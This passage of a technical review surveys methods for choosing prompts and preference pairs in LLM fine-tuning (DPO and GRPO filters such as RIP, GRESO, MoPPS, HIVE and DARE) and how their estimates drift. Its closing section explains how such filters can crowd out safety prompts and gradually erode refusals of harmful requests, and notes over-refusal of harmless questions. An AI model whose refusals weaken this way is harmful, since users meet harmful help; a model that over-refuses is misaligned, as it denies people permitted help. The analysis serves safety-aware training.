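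Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, also select pairs with small gaps, but they use the margin m instead of a reward model's scores. They compute m with a different model that has already gone through DPO, using that model's earlier checkpoint as the reference. They then keep the 10% of labelled pairs with the smallest margins. They argue that these pairs have the largest gradients because σ(−m) weights each pair's gradient.

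A weakness of that argument is that the weights σ(−m) describe the gradients of the selector model, while the policy in training has its own margins, which all start at zero if it is initialized from its reference model. The ranking also uses signed values, so a pair with a margin of −3 ranks ahead of one with 0. A negative margin means the selector prefers the rejected response, which can happen because the pair is hard or because its label is wrong.

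In one experiment on SHP, a dataset of human preferences, reward models trained on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins scored 70.6% on preference accuracy, slightly above the 70.1% from training on all the data. Models trained on the 5% with the smallest margins scored only 62.8%. Halving the data could account for some of the drop, but wrong labels may also contribute, since they should be most common among the pairs with the smallest margins.

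For DPO training, the selected 10% of pairs beat a random 10% by 0.9 to 1.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 across four datasets, and roughly matched or beat the full dataset on all four. Selection needs four forward passes per pair and no generation. In one test, selection and training together took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for training on the full dataset. But the method requires existing labeled pairs, so it can't help a developer decide which prompts to generate new responses for.

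### What explains the conflict

These studies define "gap" differently. Qi and colleagues measure a trained model's relative probabilities for responses that mostly came from other models, while RIP and eva use a reward model's scores. A pair can have a large gap by one measure and a small one by the other, as when a policy strongly prefers a response that the reward model scores only slightly higher.

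The expected gap for the same prompt also grows with the number of responses, from 2.33s with five to about 4.7s with 64. Many of the gaps below the median in RIP's experiment may therefore have been large by the standards of a five-response experiment. The worst of 64 responses is also more likely to be a failure that the policy would rarely repeat, and training against it would change little else. The number of responses can't be the whole explanation, because RIP also worked on HelpSteer2, which has two human-rated responses per prompt, raising the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.2 to 34.6.

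Prompt quality is probably the most important difference. WildChat contains story fragments, pasted code and requests with no clear question. In such a pool, a wide spread often means the policy had to guess what the user wanted. UltraFeedback, which eva and PVar used, is more carefully chosen, so a wide spread there is more likely to reflect a skill the policy shows only some of the time. RIP's other two tests help remove bad prompts, whatever the size of the gap.

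A reasonable approach would be to remove broken prompts first and then prefer a wide spread among the rest, but none of these studies tested that combination. Until someone does, a developer should test on each new pool whether a wide or narrow spread works better.

### Mean reward and agreement between reward models

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, sort prompts by the mean reward of ten responses, with a low mean indicating a hard prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO on the easiest 30% of UltraFeedback scored 38.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 34.4% for the full set and 33.5% for a random 30%. Improving the chosen responses for the hard prompts, either by sampling more or by using a 70-billion-parameter model, didn't eliminate the disadvantage of including those prompts. The benefit of dropping hard prompts depends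 on the model being trained. For the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the hardest quarter of the prompts was almost as useful as an equal number of easier ones, scoring 34.3% compared with 34.8%.

This result is compatible with RIP, which keeps prompts with a high rejected reward and a small reward gap. The worst reward is high when the mean is high and the spread is small, so RIP also tends to keep easy prompts.

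Mean reward has the drawback of depending on the overall level of a prompt's scores, which training doesn't determine for most reward models. These models learn only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and adding 5 to every score for one prompt would change none of those comparisons. This shift would raise the mean and the worst reward by 5 but leave the gap unchanged.

In practice the level carries some information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used reward models to pick the best 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. When they subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, human ratings of the selected responses fell for all six models they tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 4.

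Xiao and colleagues also checked whether two reward models with different training methods and data rank prompts similarly by difficulty. The rank correlation between the two sets of mean rewards was 0.72. Each model's hardest quarter contained about 15,000 prompts, and the two quarters shared more than 9,400, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance. Changing the policy instead of the reward model gave a correlation of 0.68.

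These figures measure agreement on the mean reward, not on the gap. Agreement on the gap could be much lower, because two reward models can give the responses to a prompt similar average scores and still score different responses highest. A selector that relies on the gap needs a separate check of how well reward models agree on it.

### Active preference learning

Active preference learning addresses the related problem of choosing which comparisons to send to human annotators or another costly judge. It usually looks for comparisons whose outcome is uncertain, which is different from looking for a small gap. If a reward model estimates one gap as 0.1 ± 0.05 and another as 0.1 ± 2, both estimates are equally small, but a label for the second would give the model much more information.

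*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (APO, 2024) chooses the prompts and response pairs whose estimated rewards are most uncertain. *ActiveDPO* (2025) uses the language model being trained as the reward model and estimates uncertainty from its gradients. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) has many models answer each prompt and uses uncertainty estimates to choose which responses to annotate. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects 50 comparisons at a time from a pool of existing pairs.

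All four save labels, not generation. The same is true of most of the gap-based methods, as the table shows.

| Method | What it selects | What must exist before selection |
|---|---|---|
| APO | Uncertain comparisons | Response pairs |
| ActiveDPO | Uncertain comparisons | Response pairs |
| ActiveUltraFeedback | Responses to annotate for each prompt | Responses from many models |
| *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* | Batches of comparisons | Response pairs |
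| Implicit reward gap | Labelled pairs | Response pairs and their labels |
| RIP | Prompts | Scored responses, 64 per prompt in the main test |
| eva | Prompts to rewrite | Several scored responses per prompt |
| PVar | Prompts | Scored responses, five per prompt in the tests |

### Predictors that see only the prompt

Few predictors estimate the spread of rewards from the prompt alone. GPS did so in one test, but not on preference data.

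Mean reward is fairly easy to predict. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) had five language models write 32 responses apiece to each of 4,000 prompts covering chat, instructions, mathematics and code. They used half the prompts to fit a linear model that predicts mean reward from an embedding of the prompt, and tested it on the other half. With one reward model, the linear model explained 46% to 59% of the variation in mean reward. Some of that came from recognising the type of task, as it explained less within mathematics (19% to 34%) and within chat (39% to 49%).

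A language model's difficulty rating may also help predict a prompt's mean reward. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of 800 prompts, and its ratings fell in the same quarter as the mean reward more than 85% of the time. That is surprisingly high, since the hardest quarters under their two reward models overlapped by only about 62%.

*Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) is the closest work to predicting the gap, though its application is different. It trains a predictor to estimate, from a user's question alone, how much each extra response would raise the best reward, in order to decide how many responses to generate before showing the user the best one. If rewards are spread symmetrically, the expected best of eight exceeds the mean by half the expected gap, or 1.42s, so a predictor of this gain also predicts the spread.

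The reward gap and the gain from extra responses differ when rewards are lopsided. If most responses are good and a few are terrible, the gap may be large, but extra responses barely improve the best one. On chat, Damani and colleagues matched the reward of a fixed number of responses with up to 10% less compute, compared with up to 50% less on mathematics and code. The saving on chat may be smaller because the spread of rewards is hard to predict, or because it varies too little between prompts for a prediction to help much.

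Prompt-only filters for DPO have selected for prompt quality instead of reward spread. In the RIP experiments, Yu, Yuan and colleagues tested four such filters. Two used a 405-billion-parameter model's ratings of each prompt, and two used tags for its topics and intentions. Models trained on the filtered prompts scored between 40.1 and 47.4 on AlpacaEval 2, below the 48.4 for the unfiltered set, but all four scored above the unfiltered set on Arena-Hard and WildBench. The better of the two rating filters reached 45.2 on WildBench, almost as high as RIP, without using any responses to choose the prompts.

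### A pilot study

A developer can use fairly little compute to find out whether the spread is predictable for a particular policy and pool. The design below extends the approach of Hasanaliyev and colleagues from the mean to the spread. It assumes a pool of 100,000 prompts.

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random. Set aside 300 for testing, and keep near-copies of a prompt on the same side of the split.
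2. Have the policy write eight responses to each prompt, with the same temperature and length limit as in the main run.
3. Score all 8,000 responses with two reward models that had different training data. Divide each model's scores by its typical standard deviation within a prompt, so that the two scales match.
4. For each of the 700 training prompts, compute the standard deviation of the first model's scores.
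5. Fit a linear model that predicts the logarithm of this standard deviation from an embedding of the prompt, its length and its type of task. Penalise large weights, as with the linear probes.
6. Predict the spread for the 300 test prompts and compute the rank correlation with the measured values. Compare it with the correlation from length and task type alone.
7. On the test prompts, let the first reward model pick the best and worst responses, and use the second model's scores to measure the gap between them.

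The logarithm keeps a few prompts with huge spreads from dominating the fit. The labels are also noisy, because a standard deviation estimated from eight responses is typically off by about 27%. If the true spread varies by about 30% from prompt to prompt, even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only about 0.72 with the measured values. If it varies by about 60%, the limit is about 0.90. A low correlation may therefore mean that the features are poor or that the prompts' true spreads hardly differ. Generating 32 responses for a few dozen test prompts would help distinguish these two explanations.

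The last step checks whether the predictor has only learned where the first reward model is noisy. The developer splits the test prompts into halves by predicted spread. If the second model's gap is clearly larger in the upper half, the predictor has found differences that show up in both models' scores. If only the first model's gap is larger, the predictor has probably found scoring errors, and training on those prompts would reinforce them. Both models might also favour long answers, so the developer can repeat the comparison using only prompts whose best and worst responses have similar lengths.

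The pilot generates 8,000 responses, 1% of the 800,000 needed to give every prompt in the pool eight. Skipping half the pool would save about 400,000, so a predictor doesn't need to be very accurate to save more responses than the pilot uses. But skipping prompts is useful only if the remaining ones train the policy at least as well as a random half would. Because the published results conflict, the pilot should also include short DPO runs on prompts with low, medium and high predicted spread, with the same number of pairs in each.

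If the spread can't be predicted from the prompt, the developer can still avoid some generation by starting with a few trial responses, as *SPEED-RL* does. The policy generates four responses, a small reward model scores them, and the policy generates four more if the spread is suitable. The estimate from four responses is typically off by about 42%, so the threshold should be lenient. Starting with two responses would save more generation, but the difference between two scores is too unreliable to show whether a prompt has a wide spread.

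## Keeping estimates current as the model changes

Estimates from a pilot study, a proxy model or a short training run describe the policy at one checkpoint, and they go out of date as training changes the policy. This *policy drift* affects any estimate the system keeps for more than a few steps.

A policy might solve a prompt 5% of the time at the start of a run, 50% in the middle and 98% at the end. The table uses G = 8.

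| Stage | Pass rate | Mixed-outcome probability | Prediction from the previous stage's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05 | 0.337 | None |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.992 | 0.337 |
| End | 0.98 | 0.149 | 0.992 |

A selector that still used the starting estimate in the middle of the run would skip the prompt when it was most useful. One that still used the middle estimate at the end would keep choosing the prompt, even though about 85% of the prompt's groups would give no training signal.

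Training on a prompt usually raises its pass rate. Training on related prompts also changes it, so a prompt's pass rate can change a lot even while the system isn't sampling that prompt.

Selection also determines which estimates get corrected. If the system overrates a prompt, it draws the prompt, sees a silent group and lowers the estimate. But it doesn't draw prompts it underrates, so those errors can last for the rest of the run.

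### Skipping recently silent prompts

GRESO, which Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Act Only When It Pays*, introduced, relies on a very simple record: whether a prompt's latest groups were silent. Let z be the number of silent groups in a row, counting back from the most recent. When the prompt comes up again, the system skips it with probability

1 − p_e^z

where p_e is a number between 0 and 1. With p_e = 0.5, the system skips a prompt half the time after one silent group, 75% of the time after two and 97% of the time after five. One mixed group resets z to zero. The skip probability never reaches 1, so the system can still find out that the policy has learned to solve a prompt.

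The method depends on silent prompts staying silent. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and compared groups across epochs. Over 90% of the prompts that were silent in a given epoch had also been silent in an earlier one. About 20% of previously silent prompts later gave mixed groups again. A workshop version of *Act Only When It Pays* claims only that silent prompts tend to stay silent in the near future.

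These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The first counts silence in *any* earlier epoch, which becomes more likely with every epoch. If every group had a 60% chance of being silent, whatever the prompt, 94% of prompts would have at least one silent group after three epochs. The second implies that about 80% of previously silent prompts were silent again, but about 80% of all prompts were silent late in the same kind of run. A fair test would compare how often previously silent prompts and other prompts are silent in the same epoch.

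The results of using the rule are more convincing, because skipping prompts at random wouldn't raise the share of mixed groups. GRESO cut rollout time by a factor of up to 2.4 and total training time by up to 2.0 compared with dynamic sampling, with similar accuracy. Wu and colleagues, who developed HIVE, found a similar benefit in their own runs. Over 1,000 steps with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dynamic sampling generated 7.6 million rollouts and GRESO generated 3.3 million. The updates used about 2.05 million rollouts (256 prompts per step, with eight rollouts each), which is roughly 62% of GRESO's total and 27% of dynamic sampling's.

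### A running estimate for each prompt

GRESO doesn't distinguish a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 from one at 0.5 if both have just given a mixed group. MoPPS, from Qu and colleagues, estimates the pass rate itself. It gives each prompt a Beta distribution, which starts at Beta(1,1). When the policy solves s of k rollouts, MoPPS updates the two counts as follows:

α_new = λα + (1 − λ) + s

β_new = λβ + (1 − λ) + (k − s)

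The constant λ sets how much of the old record to keep. At λ = 1, the counts add up, as in ThinkPrior. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the starting values and the latest group.

Suppose the policy fails the example prompt in all eight of its first attempts, which gives Beta(1,9) and an estimate of 0.10. The pass rate then climbs to 0.5, and the policy solves the prompt in four of the next eight attempts. With λ = 0.5, α becomes 0.5 + 0.5 + 4 = 5 and β becomes 4.5 + 0.5 + 4 = 9, so the new estimate is 5/14, or about 0.36. The table continues the example and compares three values of λ.

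| True pass rate | Latest result | Estimate, λ = 1 | Estimate, λ = 0.5 | Estimate, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 of 8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 4 of 8 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 8 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 0.98 | 8 of 8 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

In the third row, keeping the full record gives an estimate of 0.50, which makes the prompt look ideal even though the policy now almost always solves it. Discarding the record tracks the change best in this example, but only because the results are close to the true pass rates. Real groups of eight are noisier, so an estimate based on only one group would fluctuate.

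Qu and colleagues tested all three settings with a 3-billion-parameter model on the Countdown puzzle. Training went best at λ = 0.5, while performance dropped clearly at λ = 1 and the estimates were unstable at λ = 0. On MATH, they turned discounting off because they considered the training dynamics stable enough, so the best setting seems to depend on how fast the policy is changing.

MoPPS chooses prompts by Thompson sampling. It draws one random value from each candidate's Beta distribution and selects the prompts whose values are closest to 0.5, so prompts with uncertain estimates can still be selected. An untried prompt at Beta(1,1) has a 20% chance of drawing a value between 0.4 and 0.6. The chance is 32% at Beta(5,9) but only about 1% at Beta(1,9), so a single all-wrong group can keep a prompt out of training for a long time.

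MoPPS applies the discount to a prompt only when it draws that prompt. If it hasn't drawn the prompt for 300 steps, it treats the old result as if it were new, and the chance stays at 1%.

Across mathematics, Countdown and geometry problems with diagrams, the rank correlation between predicted and measured success rates was above 0.5 and rose during training. A variant that measured every prompt with the starting model and never updated the results worked well early on. Its correlation then fell and the policy's accuracy suffered, while the version with updates kept improving.

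Qu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error. If ε is the error after the previous update and δ is the most the pass rate can have drifted since, the new error is less than

λ(ε + δ) + (1 − λ)/2 + η

with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2kη²). The first term shows why a lower λ helps when drift is fast. As a guarantee, though, the bound is weak. For eight rollouts and 90% confidence, η is about 0.43. With λ = 0.5, the bound is then 0.68 even if the previous estimate was perfect and the pass rate hasn't moved.

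### Updating prompts that the policy hasn't tried

BOTS, the system of Shen and colleagues, updates its estimate for every prompt at every step. It first moves both Beta counts a fraction λ of the way back to their starting values, so λ is the share forgotten, whereas in MoPPS it is the share kept. If the policy has just attempted the prompt, BOTS then adds the real results. Otherwise it adds imaginary results, multiplied by a small weight ρ. It bases these on an estimate that it interpolates between a weak and a strong reference model.

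Suppose λ and ρ are both 0.1, groups contain eight rollouts, and the interpolated pass rate for an untried prompt is 0.4. Each step adds 0.1 × 8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to α and 0.48 to β, while older evidence loses 10% of its weight. A prompt that starts at Beta(1,9), with an estimate of 0.10, reaches 0.31 after 10 steps and 0.38 after 20, even though the policy hasn't attempted it again. Thompson sampling is then much more likely to select the prompt, and when it does, results from real rollouts replace the interpolated pass rate.

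A high λ lets the estimate follow the policy quickly but makes it more sensitive to chance results in the latest group. A high ρ updates estimates across the whole pool as the policy improves, but makes them depend more on the reference models, whose results became less predictive later in training. GPS and value models also update estimates for untried prompts, using a predictor that learns from the policy's latest rollouts.

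### Checking history against a fresh signal

HIVE builds on GRESO's record of silent groups. After z silent groups in a row, it gives a prompt a reward score of p_e^z or 0.01, whichever is larger. Like GRESO, it treats easy and hard prompts separately, using one value of p_e for prompts whose latest group was all correct and another for those whose latest group was all wrong. At each step, it raises each value by 0.01 if silent groups of that kind are rarer than a target and lowers it by 0.01 if they are more common. The targets are 8.3% for all-correct groups and 16.7% for all-wrong ones.

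In practice, p_e settled at about 0.05–0.15 for easy prompts and 0.6–0.9 for hard ones. At typical values of 0.1 and 0.75, three silent groups in a row give an easy prompt the minimum score of 0.01 and a hard one a score of 0.42. HIVE therefore returns to unsolved prompts far more often, which is useful because the policy may learn to solve them later.

The chance of passing this first stage depends 90% on the reward score and 10% on the response entropy from the prompt's last group. The second stage keeps the half of the remaining candidates with the highest prompt entropy under the current policy. It is meant to remove prompts whose history looks promising but is out of date.

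A prompt's history goes out of date as the model trains. Wu and colleagues sorted prompts by gradient size into high, low and zero classes at steps 500 and 1,000 of a run, and many changed class between the two. Prompts chosen from older records also had smaller gradients than prompts chosen with measurements from the current policy.

The second stage's benefit over GRESO varied by model and dataset. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HIVE generated 3.9 million rollouts, 38% fewer than GRESO's 6.3 million. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it generated only 6% fewer. On a second dataset, the reductions were 26% and 6%, respectively, and average accuracy was within 0.2 points of GRESO's.

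Prompt entropy is an indirect check because it measures uncertainty about the question's words. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between prompt entropy and response entropy, but they averaged over bins of prompts, which hides most of the scatter between individual prompts. The median prompt entropy also fell as the policy became more confident. If entropy falls by a similar amount for every prompt, the ranking stays the same and doesn't show which prompts have become too easy.

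### How inaccurate the estimates become

*DARE* compares several estimators during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The reference was the current policy's failure rate over eight fresh rollouts. The estimators were:

- similarity to a measured reference set, as in DOTS;
- the entropy of a short opening of a response;
- the policy's own rating of its chance of success;
- a discounted Beta estimate, as in MoPPS;
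- the plain average of a prompt's stored results.

All five methods had a mean absolute error above 0.25, or two rollouts out of eight. Two independent measurements of the same policy differed by about 0.17, so rollout noise explains much of the error but not all. The errors began to grow after roughly 40 steps. When each method picked prompts with a predicted pass rate of 0.5, many of the true rates were far from 0.5.

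Part of the remaining error comes from the reference pass rates, which are measured from only eight rollouts. On a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.5, even a perfect predictor would differ from the measured rate by 0.14 on average. Allowing for this, an error of 0.25 suggests that the estimates were typically about 0.2 away from the true pass rates. As with PCL's value model, an error of that size does little harm in the middle of the range. Larger errors do more harm, as when a prompt with a predicted pass rate of 0.5 has a true rate close to 0 or 1.

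Missing records, as well as drift, may have made the errors grow. The pool contained 35,512 problems, but the store of past rollouts held 4,096 entries, so most prompts had no stored results at any given time. The two methods based on past results gave those prompts a default estimate of 0.5, which becomes less accurate as the policy improves and more pass rates approach 1, even if no stored result is out of date. Reporting the error separately for prompts with and without a record would show how much each cause contributes.

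### Reweighting stored rollouts

The remedy in *DARE* is to keep old rollouts but count them according to how likely the current policy is to write them. For each stored response k, the system saves its reward r_k and its probability under the policy that wrote it. Later it computes the response's probability under the current policy, which takes one parallel pass over the text and no new generation. The weight and the new estimate are

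w_k = π_now(response k)/π_then(response k)

p̂ = Σ w_k r_k / Σ w_k

Self-normalised importance sampling weights each stored response by how likely the current policy is to write it, relative to the policy that generated it. The estimate is the correct responses' share of the total weight. Suppose two of eight stored responses are correct. The current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write each correct response and one third as likely to write each wrong one. The correct responses now count for 2 × 3 = 6 and the wrong ones for 6 × 1/3 = 2, so the estimate is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. The plain average would still be 0.25.

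The weights become unreliable when a few responses dominate the total. The effective sample size measures this:

ESS = (Σ w_k)² / Σ w_k²

Eight equal weights give an ESS of 8. If one weight is 20 and the other seven are 1, the ESS is 1.8, and the estimate depends mostly on one response. The system accepts the reweighted estimate only if the ESS is at least 3, and otherwise uses the similarity-based prediction. In the example above, where the pass rate tripled, the ESS is 3.4, just above this threshold.

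With a threshold of 3, the system kept 88.7% of the reweighted estimates and the error was 0.189. The error rose to 0.219 when the system accepted nearly all of them, and to 0.250 with a threshold of 5. The threshold was tuned on the same 200 prompts used to measure the error, so 0.189 may be slightly too low.

The ESS doesn't detect every failure. If all the stored responses to a prompt are wrong, the estimate is zero whatever the weights are, even if the policy has since learned a correct method. These prompts still need fresh rollouts.

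Long responses cause a different problem, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and small changes compound. To prevent extreme values, *DARE* limits each weight to between about 1/55 and 55. If the average log-probability per token falls by 0.004, a 1,000-token response reaches the lower limit. After enough drift, all eight stored responses may reach it. Their weights are then equal, so the ESS is at its maximum of 8 even though the estimate is just the old average. The experiments allowed responses of up to 3,072 tokens. A policy that writes 10,000 tokens per response would reach the limit after even smaller changes per token.

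### Why silence lasts while other estimates drift

GRESO works because a prompt's past results predict its future ones, while the *DARE* comparison found that past results become poor predictors within a few dozen steps. Both can be true because GRESO predicts only whether the next group will be silent, whereas *DARE* measures the error in the estimated pass rate. If a pass rate rises from 0.3 to 0.7, an old estimate is off by 0.4, but the probability of a mixed-outcome group is 0.942 both before and after.

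Pass rates near 0 and 1 also tend to move less. A silent group provides no reward signal, so if a prompt produces only silent groups, its pass rate changes mainly through training on other prompts. A prompt in the useful band provides a signal almost every time the system draws it.

The 20-epoch run by Zhou, Ling and colleagues fits this explanation. The mastered and unlearned problems made up 58% of the pool, and for most of them, a record of giving no training signal would have been a good predictor of giving none later. Another 29% improved substantially or fluctuated widely, so early estimates for those problems would soon have been wrong.

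As the policy improves, however, a prompt it occasionally solves can soon become useful, while one it nearly always solves is likely to keep producing uniform outcomes. On the arcsin √p scale of Okonkwo and colleagues, where most prompts move at about the same speed, a rise in p from 0.50 to 0.60 covers about the same distance as a rise from 0.98 to 0.998 for an easy prompt or from 0.02 to 0.06 for a hard one. The easy prompt's probability of mixed outcomes falls from 0.15 to 0.01, while the hard prompt's rises from 0.15 to 0.38. This supports revisiting hard prompts more often than easy ones, as both GRESO and HIVE aim to do.

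### How often to revisit a prompt

Anyone designing a method that skips prompts has to decide how long a prompt can go unmeasured. A system that skips a prompt 95% of the time measures it once every 20 passes through the pool on average, but many prompts will wait longer.

| Chance of skipping | Average passes per measurement | Chance of no measurement in 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.1% |
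| 80% | 5 | 11% |
| 95% | 20 | 60% |
| 99% | 100 | 90% |

Many training runs make far fewer than 20 passes over the data, so a 95% skip rate often means that the system never samples the prompt again. Even a revisit may miss an improvement. If the pass rate has risen from zero to 0.05, a group of eight attempts will include a success only 34% of the time. At a constant 95% skip rate, it would take about 59 passes over the data on average to get the first group with mixed results. GRESO's formula also makes the next visit less likely after each further group without mixed results.

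A sampling floor limits the wait only if it applies to the final decision. HIVE applies its minimum score of 0.01 in the first stage, and a prompt with low entropy can still fail the second stage every time. *DARE* draws prompts from a smooth curve that is meant to keep easy and hard ones in training. But with the published settings, the curve is so narrow that a prompt with an estimated pass rate of 0.3 is about 6,000 times less likely to be drawn than one at 0.5.

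As a simple safeguard, the developer can measure a few prompts drawn at random, whatever their estimates. If each step uses 512 prompts, measuring 200 random prompts every 50 steps adds less than 1% to the number of groups. The results show how far the estimates have drifted in each part of the range and how many skipped prompts have become useful. They can also reveal prompts that the policy has started to fail again, which matters especially for safety prompts. If many skipped prompts now give mixed groups, the developer can skip fewer prompts or discount old results faster.

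## Effects of filtering on coverage and safety behaviours

Prompts that the policy always gets right give no training signal, so most value filters drop them. Some of those prompts test behaviours that the developer wants to keep, such as refusing to help with a crime. A filter that scores prompts one at a time doesn't account for this, and it shifts training towards the subjects, languages and behaviours with middling pass rates.

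### How the mix changes

A safety prompt can have a pass rate, like a mathematics problem. *AlphaAlign* (2025) uses a program that detects refusals and compares the result with a label for whether the request is harmful. A response is correct if it refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one.

Suppose the policy refuses harmful requests 99.5% of the time. With G = 8, the probability that all eight responses are refusals is 0.995^8, or about 0.961, so the mixed-outcome probability U is about 0.039. In the table, these requests are part of a hypothetical pool from which prompts are sampled in proportion to U. The rest of the pool has an average U of 0.6.

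| Type of prompt | Share of pool | Pass rate | U | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in English | 30% | 0.50 | 0.992 | 61% |
| Mathematics in a language the policy handles poorly | 20% | 0.05 | 0.337 | 14% |
| Routine instructions | 30% | 0.94 | 0.390 | 24% |
| Harmful requests | 20% | 0.995 | 0.039 | 1.6% |

A batch of 512 prompts would contain about 8 harmful requests instead of 102, and a selector that takes only the top-ranked prompts would include none. Problems in the weaker language also lose almost a third of their share because the policy nearly always fails them, even though a developer may most want the policy to improve on these problems.

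Ramesh, Ji and colleagues measured this kind of shift in *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026). They trained a model on Countdown, logic puzzles and ARC, whose tasks require working out a rule from three examples. ARC prompts produced silent groups much more often than logic puzzles did, so ARC made up less of the filtered batches than intended. The filter was dynamic sampling, which checks real rewards, so even a perfect predictor of silent groups would skew the mix of tasks.

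A fixed cut-off can have a stronger effect. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* applied its upper limit of 80% to mathematics, code and instruction following, after five rollouts per prompt. A harmful request that the policy refuses 99.5% of the time would have about a 2.5% chance of passing that filter, because one of the five responses would have to be harmful.

In mathematics, losing easy prompts may not matter much. *Train at the Moving Edge* reports a case study in which the easy problems that HIVE kept skipping were mostly simple calculations and routine uses of formulas. Harder mathematics problems probably exercise the same skills, but they give the policy no practice at refusing harmful requests.

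Filtering can also train one side of a behaviour much more than the other. Suppose the policy wrongly refuses 30% of the time when asked a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. That prompt has a pass rate of 0.7 and a U of 0.942, so the system draws it 24 times as often as a clearly harmful request. Most safety-related updates would then teach the policy to comply. This would plausibly weaken refusals of harmful requests, though this is an inference. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) guards against the opposite problem by mixing harmless prompts into safety training, so that the policy doesn't learn to refuse everything.

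### What skipping a safety prompt loses

The fall from 20% to 1.6% is less alarming than it looks because, with uniform sampling, about 98 of the 102 safety groups in each batch would give no reward signal. Skipping those groups doesn't deprive the model of any direct practice at refusing.

Losing the other four groups does remove useful training signal. Each would usually contain one harmful answer and seven refusals, and standard GRPO would give the harmful answer an advantage of −2.65. According to a formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the update from such a group is about two thirds as strong as one from an evenly split group with the same contrast between right and wrong responses. Sampling in proportion to U reduces the number of these groups from four per step to about one every three steps. The loss would be smaller in a real pool, where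 refusal rates vary and an accurate selector favours the prompts that the model most often fails to refuse.

Skipping silent groups also removes the effect of any KL penalty on them, which discourages the policy from drifting from a reference model. A lemma in *ExTra* (2026) shows that this penalty is the only term still acting on those groups. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested this by training on 190 problems that a model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts, and the KL penalty dominated the updates. On safety prompts, the penalty would be almost zero at first and would grow if the policy's refusals began to change. Skipping silent groups does not have this effect in recipes without a KL penalty, such as DAPO.

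Filtering also makes a decline in the refusal rate harder to notice. If the rate falls to 90%, U rises to 0.570, and a selector with current estimates would raise the share of harmful requests back to 19%, while one with stale estimates would keep it at 1.6%. GRESO's rule, which always leaves some chance of sampling each prompt, would eventually correct the estimates, but possibly too late.

The few safety prompts that remain are still enough to reveal a decline in refusals. Eight prompts give about 66 responses per step. At a refusal rate of 99.5%, about one response every three steps would be harmful, compared with almost seven per step at 90%. A selector that keeps a separate record for each prompt can miss this change. If the pool contains 2,000 harmful requests, each one comes up only about once every 240 steps, so most estimates stay out of date. Combining the results for all harmful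 requests would reveal the decline within a step or two.

### DPO pairs and graded rewards

In DPO, removing a safety prompt can remove direct training in refusal, even if the policy always refuses that prompt. A developer can pair a refusal with a harmful answer written by another model. The weight on that pair's gradient starts at 0.5 no matter how unlikely the policy is to write the harmful answer, so the pair still trains the policy to prefer the refusal. If the policy wrote both responses and both are refusals, the pair only trains it to prefer the refusal that the reward model scores higher.

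A preference filter can remove such prompts unintentionally, as RIP's did. Developers usually choose DPO pairs once, before training, so the removed prompts can't be selected later.

With graded rewards, a group of eight refusals usually still produces a training signal. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey et al., 2026), a judge graded responses to harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful). The final answer counted for 75% of the reward and the visible reasoning for 25%. If seven responses are completely safe and the eighth refuses after reasoning graded 3, the seven each get a reward of 1 and the eighth gets 0.875. Standard GRPO would then give the eighth an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been fully harmful.

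Skipping this prompt therefore loses a gradient that may teach safer reasoning or may reflect only arbitrary differences in how the judge scores refusals. A filter that caps mean reward, like the one Chen, Aida and colleagues used for document images, would probably drop the prompt because its mean reward is 0.984.

### Forgetting during other training

No published experiment appears to train the same model with and without a prompt filter and then compare refusals, over-refusal, honesty or performance in minority languages. The closest is a test by Kim and Kumar that dropped individual rollouts whose answers already had the highest safety score. The model's answers to harmful prompts stayed about as safe. But that run was part of safety training, so it doesn't show what happens when a filter removes safety prompts from a run that consists mostly of mathematics.

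Any harm from filtering must therefore be inferred from experiments on forgetting. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) used five sets of harmful requests to compare models before and after training on mathematics or code. The table combines the results, weighting each set by its number of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
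|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitating reasoning examples (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
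| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitating reasoning examples (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

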